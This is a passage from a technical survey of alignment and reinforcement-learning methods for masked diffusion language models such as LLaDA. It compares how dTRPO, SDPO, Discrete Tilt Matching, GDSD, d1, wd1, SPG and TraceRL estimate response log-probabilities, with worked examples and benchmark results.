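The difficulty of this case depends on the size of the steps. If the method still selects 10% of the tokens, each step on a 512-token response fills in about 51 of them. If the tokens' log-ratios are independent, the variance is about the same as with 16 blocks, because both estimates score about 10% of the response. But predicting 51 tokens independently is a much cruder approximation than predicting three. All 51 also come from a single state, so the estimate can miss what the policy has learned about earlier or later stages of generation.

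The comparison with the original LLaDA shows that the training signal is useful, but not that the estimated log-ratios are accurate. Training LLaDA once with one sampled state per response and again with several would be a better test of their accuracy.

### Which trajectory does the estimate describe?

The proof that the estimate is unbiased starts from a fixed trajectory, but preference pairs don't include one, so dTRPO has to reconstruct the intermediate states by masking the finished text again. The sampled step determines roughly how much of a block to mask. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues don't specify which positions they mask, and the meaning of the estimate depends on that choice.

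If developers mask positions at random, as in pre-training, and dTRPO also selects the newly unmasked tokens at random, the estimate is unbiased for the average log-ratio over trajectories with random orders. Developers could then estimate the same average with less noise by taking three times the mean log-ratio over all the masked tokens in the block, instead of adding up the log-ratios of three random tokens. This would need no extra passes, since the network already makes those predictions.

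If dTRPO masks at random but selects the most confident tokens, the sampled steps no longer form trajectories. In the "New Zealand" example, confidence-based unmasking always writes "New" first, and the log-ratio is 0.470. With random masks, "New" is still masked in half of the second-step states, so the estimate sometimes counts "New" in both steps, and its average rises to 0.529.

The distortion could be much larger in a block of 32 tokens. Suppose the ranking of positions by confidence stays the same, and the ten states have 32, 29, 26 and so on down to 5 masked tokens. In a real trajectory, no token is selected more than once. With random masks, the most confident token is selected whenever it is masked, which happens in 5.8 of the ten states on average. The least confident token is never selected, because at least four more confident ones are always masked with it. In practice the ranking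 changes as the model reveals tokens, so the imbalance would be less extreme, but the estimate would still give too much weight to high-confidence tokens.

The model also learns less from easy tokens. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the policy can raise its log-ratio by at most 0.01. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in fast decoding, where the tokens predicted most confidently are often the least informative.

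Researchers who train models on their own outputs have criticised random masking for a related reason. *DiRL* (2025) argues that random masking leaves a mismatch between the training objective and the trajectory the model followed, and the *dLLM-RL* project makes the same point about confidence-based decoders. These researchers can record the trajectory as the model generates text.

Developers can still build a plausible trajectory for a dataset response by replaying generation with the response's own tokens, as Turok and colleagues do for exact scoring. Xu and colleagues call the result a teacher-forced trajectory. *Learning When to Commit* (2026) uses this idea to train models to finish in fewer steps. A frozen model sets the order in which the tokens of a correct response are revealed. It considers only tokens to which it already assigns a reasonably high probability, and favours those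 that make the remaining tokens easier to predict. A second model then trains on the resulting states.

Developers could generate the states for dTRPO by replaying each response through the reference policy, using the decoder's rule for choosing positions. This would take fairly little compute for a block-wise model, because the text of every block is known in advance and one packed pass could advance all the blocks by one step. Ten steps would take about ten passes per response, or 20 per pair, and developers would run them only once because the reference policy never changes.

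A rougher reconstruction might need only one pass. *Dependency-Aware Revocable Decoding for Efficient Diffusion Large Language Model Inference* (2026) ranks the remaining positions by the model's confidence at a given moment, then compares that ranking with the order in which the model later fills them in, one at a time. For LLaDA on GSM8K, and for the multimodal model MMaDA on the image dataset Flickr30K, the ranking predicted the later order much better than left-to-right order did. Developers could therefore rank the positions once, with the block fully masked, and use that ranking for every step. The ranking may be less reliable at that point, when the model has seen none of the block's words.

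Replaying text the model didn't generate also requires deciding what "confidence" means. *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026) notes that researchers use "confidence-based decoding" for two different rules. Under the first, the model picks the masked position where its most likely token has the highest probability, then samples a token there. Under the second, it samples a token at every masked position and keeps only the one with the highest probability.

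The two rules agree if the model always chooses its top guess, but they lead to different ways of replaying a dataset response. Suppose the model gives "nine" a 95% probability at a position where the response contains "ten". A replay based on the top guess fills in this position early and scores "ten" when its probability is very low. A replay based on the probability of the response's own word fills it in late, when more of the sentence is visible. In the pseudocode for dTRPO, the scheduler receives only the masked text, which fits a replay based on the top guess.

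The comparison of schedules covered selecting tokens at random and selecting them by confidence. Random masks are consistent only with the first schedule, and masks that follow the confidence order are consistent only with the second. Unless Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the masks for each schedule, at least one of the two estimates was biased, yet the benchmark results were close. The exact trajectory may therefore matter less than the theory suggests, at least for a run of about 490 small updates.

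### Three tokens in training, one in evaluation

The number of tokens per step also differed between training and evaluation. The training objective assumed ten steps of three tokens, but Zhang and colleagues set Fast-dLLM v2's confidence threshold to 1.0 in their benchmark tests. A network's confidence almost never reaches exactly 1, so the model wrote one token per step and took 32 steps to finish a block.

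During training, the policy predicts all three tokens from the same state, but during evaluation it predicts them one at a time, each conditioned on the earlier ones. The training estimate therefore misses some of what the policy has learned about how the tokens depend on one another. The one-step estimate has the same kind of error, but the error should be smaller when the model fills in only three of 32 positions.

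Developers could remove the mismatch by training with 32 steps per block and one token per step, but this would make the estimate noisier. If each token's log-ratio varies independently with variance v, the variance per block is 32² × v = 1,024v, compared with 10² × 3v = 300v for the existing settings. The change might still be worthwhile, because in the ablations reducing the noise made little difference and larger steps made the model worse.

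The best setting also depends on how developers plan to use the model. A model meant to write several tokens at once might benefit from training with steps that unmask the same number of tokens. The benchmark scores don't show whether it would, because they measure the model only when it writes one token at a time.

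## Can each unmasking step be aligned without the probability of the whole response?

The methods described so far all estimate a log-ratio for a whole response or trajectory, even when they sample only a few of its terms. Another group of methods trains the network without estimating that log-ratio. For each partly masked state, they derive the predictions that would make the finished responses follow the ideal policy, and train the network towards those predictions.

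### What the ideal policy predicts at each state

The ideal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. The same rule applies at a state, among the responses that can still result from it. The target probability of a token v at a masked position is

target(v | state) = E[exp(r/β) · 1(token is v) | state] / E[exp(r/β) | state]

Both averages are over the reference model's completions of the state. The result is the reference prediction, reweighted towards tokens that tend to appear in high-reward responses.

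Suppose the reference writes one word at a time, and the reward makes exp(r/β) equal to 4 for "New Zealand" and 1 for everything else:

| Response | Reference | Ideal policy |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 0.40 | 0.727 |
| Costa Rica | 0.40 | 0.182 |
| New Rica | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| Costa Zealand | 0.10 | 0.045 |

The targets at three of the states are:

| State | Predicted word | Reference | Target | Average of exp(r/β) |
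|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words masked | "New" | 0.50 | 0.773 | 2.2 |
| "New" visible | "Zealand" | 0.80 | 0.941 | 3.4 |
| "Costa" visible | "Rica" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |

A network that learned these targets would write "New Zealand" with probability 0.773 × 0.941 = 0.727, exactly as the ideal policy does.

The normaliser of each state, in the last column, is hard to compute because it depends on every possible completion. In *Steering Masked Discrete Diffusion Models via Discrete Denoising Posterior Prediction*, Rector-Brooks, Hasan and colleagues (2024) trained masked models towards such targets and proposed three ways to handle the normaliser: estimate it from sampled completions, train a model to predict it, or avoid it with a reward that has a usable gradient. The three later methods below deal with it differently.

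### Stepwise decomposition

Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Diffusion Trajectory Alignment via Stepwise Decomposition*, start from the objective of trajectory-level DPO and split it into one problem per step. For every state, the policy should maximise

E[r(y)] − β_t · KL(policy's completion ‖ reference's completion)

Here a completion is a one-step (mean-field) prediction of all the masked tokens. It takes one forward pass and produces finished text, so an ordinary reward model can score it. The solution has the familiar form of the reference model's completion probabilities times exp(r/β_t), divided by the state's normaliser.

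To turn this into a loss, Han and colleagues define two distributions over completions. One is proportional to the reference probability times exp(r). The other is proportional to the reference probability times exp(β_t × log-ratio). The two are identical exactly when the policy is the solution, so training can minimise the KL divergence between them. With N scored responses to the same prompt, this becomes a cross-entropy:

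loss = −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

qᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

pᵢ = exp(β_t · S(yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(β_t · S(yⱼ))

S(y) is again the sum of log [μ_θ / μ_ref] over the masked tokens of y. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the target shares qᵢ are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The policy's shares all start at one third, so the loss raises the best response's share and lowers the other two, the worst one most. The method, called SDPO, therefore uses the size of the rewards as well as their order.

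For a preference pair, Han and colleagues set the reward to 0 for the preferred response and −∞ for the rejected one, and set β_t to β divided by the masked share t. This gives the same formula as the D2-DPO loss for masked models, which Borso and colleagues derived from whole trajectories. The stepwise view therefore gives a new justification for an existing loss when the data are pairs, and a new loss only when there are more than two responses or numerical rewards.

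The practical loss also lacks an advantage of DPO, where β log Z(x) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. SDPO masks each response separately, so the two generally have different states with different normalisers. Suppose it compares "New Zealand" with "New" visible and "Costa Rica" with "Costa" visible. In the table of targets, the log-ratio should be 0.163 for "Zealand" and 0 for "Rica". With the same β at every step, the loss with numerical rewards would pull the two log-ratios 1.386 apart, which is the whole difference in reward, even though the visible words had already determined most of that difference. Dividing β by t reduces the gap to 0.693 because only half the words are masked, but this is still about four times the correct 0.163. Han and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the normaliser properly would require sampling many completions for every state, and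 keep the simpler loss because it is efficient and works well.

### When do the steps add up?

Han and colleagues prove that solving all the per-step problems also solves the trajectory problem, but for a particular reward. This chain reward adds up a term for each step:

log { E[exp(r/β_t) | next state] / E[exp(r/β_t) | current state] }

Both averages use completions that the reference model predicts from the current state, but the one in the numerator includes only those that match the newly unmasked tokens. A step therefore gets credit if it makes good completions more likely.

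If the upper average of one step always equalled the lower average of the next, the terms in between would cancel, leaving the final reward minus a constant. This equality requires the same β_t at every step, which the weighting by t rules out. It also requires predictions of whole completions that stay consistent as words appear, and one-step predictions don't stay consistent. With both words masked, the reference gives all four pairs a probability of 0.25, because it predicts each word independently. The per-step solution then predicts "New" with probability 0.714 instead of 0.773, and writes "New Zealand" 67.2% of the time instead of 72.7%.

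On a DNA task, Han and colleagues compared the chain reward with the final reward for 150 trajectories, found a correlation of 0.78, and concluded that one is a good substitute for the other. But the trajectories came in equal numbers from the model before, during and after training. Training raises both rewards, so the correlation within any one model could be lower. Han and colleagues did not repeat the test on language.

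### SDPO on DNA, proteins and chat

The strongest results are in biology. Han and colleagues trained a model to write 200-letter DNA sequences that switch genes on in a type of liver cell. SDPO reached a predicted activity of 6.30, compared with 2.97 for D2-DPO, 4.60 for VRPO and 5.61 for DRAKES, which passes the reward's gradient back through generation. After learning from about 700,000 measured sequences, the model trained on two further rounds of 10,000 of its own samples, scored by a reward model, so the training wasn't purely offline.

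In the protein task, the model proposes a sequence that should fold into a given shape, and the reward is predicted stability. SDPO scored 1.40 against 1.10 for DRAKES, though slightly fewer of its proteins were both stable and close to the intended shape (75.5% against 78.6%). Without fresh samples, SDPO's score rose from 0.53 with two responses per comparison to 1.12 with 25, then levelled off. With two responses, it scored about the same as D2-DPO (0.50) and VRPO (0.55), as one would expect if the losses are nearly the same on pairs. Most of SDPO's advantage here seems to come from comparing many scored responses.

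For language, Han and colleagues had only preference pairs. They trained LLaDA on eight A100 GPUs for two passes over UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, with β set to 1.0 and 256 pairs per update. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a GPT-4 model's, here corrected for length.

| Training | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaDA) | 78.6 | 52.9 | 10.6 |
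| D2-DPO | 78.1 | 53.8 | 12.1 |
| SDPO | 81.2 | 55.1 | 14.2 |

SDPO improves all three scores. Its lead over D2-DPO is harder to interpret because the two formulas are equivalent for preference pairs, so the lead may come from differences in tuning or implementation. The derivation assumes that the reference model generated the responses, but UltraFeedback predates LLaDA and contains other models' answers.

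### Discrete Tilt Matching

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Tilt Matching*, avoid computing the normaliser by letting the network learn the averages. Their method, DTM, generates responses with the current model, scores them, masks them at random and trains the network to recover the masked tokens. This is ordinary pre-training except for a weight on each response:

loss = −exp(h · r(y)) · Σᵢ log μ_θ(token i | state), over the masked tokens i

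When the same state arises from several responses, the best single prediction is the weighted frequency of each token among them. This is the target formula, with h in place of 1/β. Cross-entropy training, with the usual extra weight for the masked share, produces probabilities that add up to one, so there is no need to calculate the denominator. Chen and colleagues prove that the target is the loss's only minimiser, and that the excess loss limits how far the model's responses can be from the ideal distribution.

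Applying a strong tilt all at once would give a few responses nearly all the weight, so DTM tilts in stages. It trains with a small h, replaces the old model with the new one, generates fresh responses and repeats. After stages whose h values sum to A, the target is the original model's distribution times exp(A · r), so A corresponds to 1/β.

Small stages create a different problem. The weights are then all close to 1, so most of the gradient is noise from which tokens happened to occur. Chen and colleagues reduce it with a control variate, a term that changes the noise but not the average. They replace the weighted token with

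μ_old(v | state) + (exp(h · r) − 1) · 1(token is v)

Suppose "New" is visible, the old model gives "Zealand" a probability of 0.8, and the weights are 1.1 for "New Zealand" and 1 for "New Rica". The plain loss uses the targets (1.1, 0) when the response ends in "Zealand" and (0, 1) when it ends in "Rica". The control variate changes these to (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.2). Both pairs of targets average to (0.88, 0.20), but the targets with the control variate hardly vary. The averages agree only if the old model's predictions match the token frequencies in its own responses, which confidence-based unmasking doesn't guarantee.

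Chen and colleagues tested these precautions on a model with 8.9 million parameters, trained to find paths through a fixed 41 × 41 maze. They then rewarded paths that stayed away from the centre. With the control variate and h = 2.5, the model earned the highest rewards and still produced a variety of routes. Without the control variate, or with h = 7.5, it produced only a few nearly identical paths.

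They then trained LLaDA separately for each of four tasks. These are the results for 256-token responses, next to SPG:

| Test | LLaDA | SPG | DTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 27.7 | 94.0 | 99.2 |
| Countdown | 16.8 | 70.7 | 81.3 |
| MATH500 | 32.4 | 40.0 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K | 77.2 | 86.1 | 81.6 |

DTM is better on puzzles and worse on mathematics, though the gap in mathematics narrows to one to two points with 512 tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that better predictions at single states don't lead directly to coherent reasoning over a long answer. The size of the tilt may matter too. They used h = 6 for Countdown, which gives a correct answer about 400 times the weight of a failed one. They used h = 1 for the mathematics tasks, where a correct answer had only about seven times the weight of a wrong one in each stage.

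The choice of states mattered about as much as the choice of method. LLaDA generates in blocks, so Chen and colleagues masked tokens in only one block at a time, with earlier blocks complete and later ones fully masked. On Countdown this gave 81%, against 67% when they masked the whole response at random. Gromadskii, Li and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect on DNA with *IDRF*, a method for models that finish in a few steps. When they kept the model close to its reference on states it had visited, 95.3% of its sequences passed a test for biological plausibility, against 52.5% when they used masked copies of its finished sequences instead.

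### Guided Denoiser Self-Distillation

In distillation, one model learns to reproduce another's predictions. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GDSD*, build the teacher from the model itself. For each prompt, the current model writes several responses, and each response's advantage A(y) is its reward minus the group's average. The teacher's prediction for the masked tokens is

log teacher = (1 − β) · log μ_old + β · log μ_ref + ψ · A(y) − log Z(state)

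Here μ_old is the model that wrote the responses, and ψ sets the strength of the reward. The trained model matches the teacher by minimising the squared difference between the two log-probabilities. In practice Tang and colleagues separate the reference into its own term:

loss = [log (μ_θ / μ_old) − ψ · A(y)]² + β · [log (μ_θ / μ_ref)]²

with each logarithm summed over the masked tokens. A response with a positive advantage becomes more probable and one with a negative advantage less so. This is an advantage over exponential weights like DTM's, which leave bad responses with almost no influence.

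This loss no longer contains the normaliser. In the simpler version of GDSD, Tang and colleagues leave it out. In the other, they centre the log-probabilities by subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary at each position, which removes anything that is the same for every token, including log Z(state). But centring also lets the model raise a token's centred value by making words it would never write even less probable, without making the token itself much more likely.

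The derivation also assumes that the teacher's predictions for different positions are independent, but the reward generally makes them dependent. If both words are masked and each has a probability of 0.5 before the tilt, the tilt gives "New Zealand" a probability of 0.571, but multiplying the tilted probabilities of the two words gives 0.510.

GDSD is closer to ELBO methods than Tang and colleagues suggest when they present it as free of the ELBO and its biases. GDSD also multiplies the log-probabilities by 1/t, which makes the quantity in the first bracket the same one-mask estimate that ELBO methods use for a log-ratio. The remaining difference is that GDSD squares the error for each mask separately, while an ELBO method would average over masks before squaring. EMBR likewise fits log-ratios to rewards by squared error, but on a fixed set of responses.

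The table shows accuracy averaged over three response lengths. ESPO is a reinforcement learning method that uses the ELBO.

| Model and test | Before | ESPO | GDSD | GDSD, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, Sudoku | 8.5 | 71.8 | 81.3 | 91.4 |
| Dream, Countdown | 11.2 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 83.5 |
| LLaDA, Sudoku | 15.7 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
| LLaDA, Countdown | 18.7 | 81.0 | 83.1 | 80.4 |
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 75.9 | 82.4 | 85.4 | 84.0 |
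| LLaDA, MATH500 | 37.0 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| LLaDA, HumanEval+ | 31.7 | 34.6 | 38.6 | 39.2 |

The gains over ESPO are large for Dream and mostly modest for LLaDA. Centring improves Dream's scores considerably but lowers LLaDA's on three of the five tests, even though it raised the training reward. Tang and colleagues suspect overfitting. They evaluated each run every 100 updates and reported the checkpoint with the highest average accuracy, which favours noisy runs with many checkpoints. The scores can't be used to rank GDSD against DTM, because Chen and colleagues included three solved Sudoku puzzles in each prompt and Tang and colleagues included none.

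### Where the reference enters

| Method | Responses it learns from | Role of the reference | Treatment of the normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | A fixed set, sometimes with fresh samples | Part of every log-ratio | Treats it as equal for the responses compared |
| DTM | Its own, refreshed at each stage | Starting point only | Learns the averages implicitly |
| GDSD | Its own | A separate penalty | Omits it or removes it by centring |

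SDPO is the closest to DPO, since every comparison includes a frozen copy of the model. DTM doesn't use the original model after the first stage. Its distance from the original depends on the total tilt and on each stage reaching its target before the next begins, because errors carry over. GDSD keeps a frozen copy, but with β between 0.0001 and 0.05 the pull towards it is weak, and it is mainly the model from a few updates earlier that limits each change.

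### Dividing the reward among the steps

None of these methods needs the probability of the response, but they all require knowing how much each step contributed to the outcome. We can calculate this from the normalisers. *VGAS* (2026) calls the logarithm of a state's normaliser its soft value, which is roughly the reward to expect from that state, with good endings counting for more. In the first example, the soft value rises from log 2.2 to log 3.4 when "New" appears, and to log 4 when "Zealand" does. The first word therefore contributes 0.435 and the second 0.163, which are exactly the log-ratios that the targets specify.

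Measuring this directly would take a lot of computation. Suppose a model writes a response in 128 steps and a good estimate takes 100 completions per state. Completing every state along one trajectory 100 times would take more than 800,000 forward passes, compared with 128 to write the response. If good endings are rare, 100 completions may not include any.

SDPO and GDSD avoid the extra computation by making the credit proportional to the share of tokens still masked, so a decisive word and a comma get equal credit. DTM can in principle learn how to divide the credit correctly, because it trains on many responses that pass through similar states. But a state with half of a long answer visible will almost never occur twice, so the network has to generalise from states that resemble it. *DTCA* (2026) points out that a reward for the finished response doesn't identify which tokens helped the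 later steps. *DACA-GRPO* (2026) gives more credit to steps that made the model more confident about the tokens still to come. This requires no extra completions, but a step can also make the model more confident of a wrong answer.

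## How is the probability estimated when a model trains on its own outputs?

In online reinforcement learning, the model generates the training responses, so developers can record each trajectory instead of reconstructing it from a finished text. The reward usually comes from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is right or a program passes its tests, rather than from human preferences. Because the responses come from a slightly older version of the model, many methods need an importance ratio, which is the probability of a response under the current policy divided by its probability under the version that generated it. Keeping the model close to a frozen reference policy requires a third probability, that of the response under the reference policy.

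### Group-relative policy optimization

Most of these methods start from group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard algorithm for autoregressive models. As in GDSD, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and a response's advantage A is its reward minus the group's average. If two of six answers are right and earn a reward of 1, each right answer has an advantage of 0.67 and each wrong one −0.33. Training then maximises

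average over tokens of min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

ρ is the importance ratio for one token, π_θ(token) / π_old(token), where π_old is the version of the model that generated the responses. The clip limits how much the model can gain from one batch. With ε at 0.2, raising a good token's probability from 0.50 to 0.65 gives a ratio of 1.3, but only 1.2 counts, so raising the probability above 0.60 has no further benefit.

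Generating responses takes most of the training time, so developers usually make several updates on each batch. On the first update, the policy and the old policy are identical, so every ratio is 1 and only the gradient of the log-probability matters. From the second update on, the value of the ratio matters too. The schedule factors cancel in this ratio, as they do in the comparison with a reference policy. But GRPO uses the ratio itself, whereas DPO uses the logarithm of a ratio, and exponentiating an estimated log-ratio magnifies its errors. If the estimated log-ratio is too high by 0.5, the ratio is 65% too high.

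### One pass from a fully masked response

Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *d1*, adapted GRPO to LLaDA with the cheapest possible estimate. They mask the whole response, run the network once, and read off the probability of every token:

log π(token k | x) ≈ log μ(token k | x′, whole response masked)

Adding these up gives the estimate for the whole response. x′ is the prompt with some of its tokens masked at random. Each estimate takes one forward pass per model, whereas LLaDA's developers averaged over 128 masks to estimate a log-probability.

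This is the one-step (mean-field) estimate, so it has the bias described earlier. It also trains only the network's predictions from a fully masked response, so later unmasking steps can improve only because they use the same weights.

Randomly masking the prompt changes the example slightly at each update, which reduces overfitting. Zhao and colleagues write that developers typically make about two updates per batch, but random prompt masks allowed 12 or even 24. Masking 10% or 30% of the prompt worked best, but masking 70% made training deteriorate sharply after about 3,000 steps.

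They trained a separate model for each task in the second and third rows below. The scores are for 256-token responses.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaDA) | 76.7 | 32.4 | 19.5 | 6.7 |
| GRPO | 79.8 | 37.2 | 31.3 | 12.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 81.1 | 38.6 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| GRPO, one model for all four tasks | 78.2 | 36.6 | 19.5 | 15.7 |

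GRPO improved every score even with this crude estimate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a single model for all tasks keeps the gains, but at this length that model showed no improvement on Countdown. As in the GDSD experiments, the scores for the trained models are the best from many checkpoints.

### Removing the ratio

Tang, Dolga and colleagues (2025), in *wd1*, kept d1's one-step estimate but removed the importance ratio, because exponentiating a rough log-ratio can greatly increase its error. Their loss is a weighted sum of log-probabilities:

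loss = (1/G) · Σᵢ (w⁻ᵢ − w⁺ᵢ) · log π_θ(yᵢ | x)

w⁺ᵢ = exp(ψ · Aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ψ · Aⱼ)

w⁻ᵢ = exp(−ψ · Aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−ψ · Aⱼ)

G is the number of responses in the group, and ψ sets how strongly the weights depend on the advantage. Suppose ψ is 1 and one of three answers is right. The right answer gets a net weight of 0.42 and each wrong one gets −0.21. These weights are proportional to GRPO's advantages of 0.67 and −0.33, so in this example the main difference from GRPO is that the ratio is missing.

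The wd1 loss needs only the response's probability under the current policy. With eight updates per batch, Tang and colleagues count eight forward passes per response for wd1 and ten for d1, and report that a batch takes 81.2 seconds with wd1, down from 103.5 with d1. Their derivation includes a term that pulls the policy towards the reference policy, but they set its weight, β, to zero in the experiments.

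In a comparison using 256-token responses, wd1 scored 51.2% on Countdown against 25.8% for d1, and 80.8% on GSM8K against 78.2%. The two tied on MATH500 at 34.4%. The largest difference was on Sudoku, where wd1 scored 76.4% and d1 scored 17.6%. Much of that difference may come from longer training, since wd1 scored only 25.2% after 5,000 steps and reached 76.4% after 12,500.

The negative weights were essential. When Tang and colleagues removed w⁻, so that the model only learned to imitate responses in proportion to their quality, accuracy fell to 13.7% on Countdown and 65.7% on GSM8K, both below the untrained model's scores.

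An extension, wd1++, also uses the model's intermediate predictions. At each unmasking step the network predicts every masked position, although the decoder keeps only a few of those predictions. Together they form a complete response that a program can score. wd1++ reached 84.5% on GSM8K and 44.2% on MATH500 after only 20 training steps. However, most of the improvement on MATH500 came from updating all the model's weights instead of training a small set of added ones (LoRA). When Tang and colleagues made that change to plain wd1, its score rose from 39.0% to 43.6%.

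### Using more than one masked copy

DiffuCoder, a diffusion model for programming built from Qwen2.5-Coder, uses pairs of complementary masks. The first copy of the response hides some of the tokens, and the second hides all the others. The estimate for each token comes from the copy in which it is masked:

log π(token k | x) ≈ log μ(token k | the copy that hides token k)

A pair of complementary masks takes two forward passes and scores every token exactly once. Two independent masks that each hide half the response would miss about a quarter of the tokens and score another quarter twice. Complementary masks therefore reduce the noise, but they don't remove the bias from showing the network words that the decoder would write later. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports a gain of 4.4% from this training on EvalPlus, a set of programming tests,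 with about 21,000 training samples.

ESPO, introduced in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), treats the whole response as one action and uses its ELBO in place of the log-probability. It estimates the ELBO from two to four masks, whereas training on every unmasking step would take between 50 and 1,000 passes. Because the ratio covers a whole response, errors in the ELBO can change it greatly. For example, an error of 3 in the log-ratio multiplies the ratio by about 20. ESPO therefore needs extra measures to stabilise the ratio.

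SPG avoids ratios, like wd1, and chooses its bound according to the sign of the advantage:

objective = average of A · ELBO(y) if A ≥ 0, or A · U(y) if A < 0

U is the upper bound described earlier or, in the best version, an equal mixture of that bound and the ELBO. Wang and colleagues use two masked copies per response in their experiments, with no term to keep the model close to a reference policy. The remaining bias comes from the gap between the bounds and the true log-probability, and from estimating the upper bound with so few copies.

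A simpler way to avoid lowering an ELBO is to add a constant to the rewards so that none is negative. In theory, this leaves the best policy unchanged when the reward depends only on the finished response. In tests, accuracy on Countdown was 25% to 32%, compared with 70% for SPG. Like the wd1 test without negative weights, this suggests that training needs to directly lower the probability of bad responses.

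Accuracy also depends on where the masks fall. Like DTM, SPG masks tokens at random in only one block at a time, to match how LLaDA generates. Compared with random masks over the whole response, this raised accuracy from 62.8% to 69.9% on Countdown and from 36.9% to 38.4% on MATH500, averaged over three response lengths. With the pure upper bound, it raised Countdown accuracy by 24 points but did not improve MATH500.

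Wang and colleagues trained or tested the main methods under the same conditions. They reimplemented UniGRPO, which is GRPO with an ELBO estimate from random masks. LLaDA 1.5 is the model trained offline with VRPO. The scores are for 256-token responses.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaDA) | 77.2 | 32.4 | 16.8 | 27.7 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 80.5 | 32.2 | 21.1 | 26.9 |
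| d1, without supervised fine-tuning | 80.6 | 36.0 | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| wd1 | 81.5 | 37.4 | 52.3 | 32.1 |
| UniGRPO | 82.5 | 37.4 | 43.0 | 67.0 |
| SPG | 86.1 | 40.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

The comparison between d1 and UniGRPO is the most informative about estimators because both use GRPO. Replacing the one-step estimate with the ELBO added about two points on GSM8K and one on MATH500, but 12 on Countdown and 35 on Sudoku. The filled cells of a Sudoku grid constrain one another, and a one-step estimate can't measure whether the model has learned those constraints.

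The Sudoku scores differ from those in the d1 and wd1 papers because Wang and colleagues included three solved puzzles in each prompt and tested only on grids whose solutions were absent from training. LLaDA 1.5 isn't directly comparable with the online methods either, because its developers trained it on 350,000 general preference pairs, while the online methods trained on each task separately.

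### Scoring the recorded trajectory

The methods so far mostly discard the order in which the model wrote its response. Keeping that order lets developers score each token in the state from which the model actually predicted it, but an exact calculation takes one forward pass per unmasking step. Several methods reduce the cost by merging neighbouring steps:

log π(τ | x) ≈ Σₖ Σᵢ log μ(token i | state at the start of segment k)

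The inner sum covers the tokens that the model filled in during segment k. As in the rest of this line of work, the formula leaves out the choice of positions. If LLaDA writes 512 tokens in 256 steps, merging every eight steps reduces the passes from 256 to 32. The bias comes from predicting all the tokens in a segment from the same state, as if they were independent. With only one segment, the estimate is the same as d1's one-step estimate, apart from the masks on the prompt.

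Wang and colleagues use this approach in d2-StepMerge, for ordinary masked models such as LLaDA. They prove an upper bound on its error that shrinks as more steps are scored. The one-pass version of d2 described earlier avoids this error, but only for models that follow its attention restrictions when they generate.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models*, combine merged steps with GRPO's clipped ratios in a method called TraceRL. The ratio for each token is

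ρ = μ_θ(token | state at the start of its segment) / μ_old(token | the same state)

For a block-wise model, one packed pass can evaluate one state from every block, so a response in blocks of four tokens takes at most four passes, however long it is. TraceRL and dTRPO both pack states this way, but TraceRL evaluates all of them, while dTRPO samples only one per block. TraceRL can also train a second network to predict the reward from each state. Comparing each step with that prediction gives less noisy advantages than assigning the same advantage to the whole response.

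Wang and colleagues trained SDAR models on 8,000 of the harder problems in the MATH training set. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 70.2% to 75.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 74.3% to 78.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, the smaller model gained only one point, from 90.2% to 91.2%. Both trained models beat Qwen2.5-7B's 74.0% on MATH500, but SDAR's developers started from the newer Qwen3, and the larger model matched Qwen2.5 before this training. The results can't be compared with SPG's, since SPG started from LLaDA, which scores 32.4% on MATH500 before training.

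Skipping some steps also saves passes. RLDF, the method by He and colleagues mentioned earlier, scores only some of the recorded steps, mainly the uncertain ones. The resulting estimate of the trajectory's probability is biased unless the steps are reweighted, but the skipped steps may contribute little because the model learns less from easy tokens. Ma and colleagues list a related method, STP, that leaves out late steps and some token updates to make training faster and more stable.

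Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, also select the uncertain steps, but give each step its own advantage:

gradient = average of Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log π(τₜ₋₁ | τₜ, x)

One way to estimate Aₜ is to have the model fill in all the remaining tokens at once and then score the result. This avoids generating many full completions from every state. But early in a long answer, a one-step completion is often incoherent, so its reward may be a poor measure of how good the state is.

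The recorded trajectory also includes the order in which the model filled the positions. Raajesh and colleagues also train on this order through the position term, which produced the gain of about two to four points reported earlier.

### Is the exact trajectory worth the cost?

In the SPG experiments, Wang and colleagues reimplemented a method that trains on every recorded step and found it slower and less accurate than SPG. Each update took 7.5 minutes on eight A100 chips, compared with 0.6 minutes for SPG. Averaged over three response lengths, its accuracy was 35.5% on MATH500 and 46.1% on Countdown, compared with 38.4% and 69.9% for SPG.

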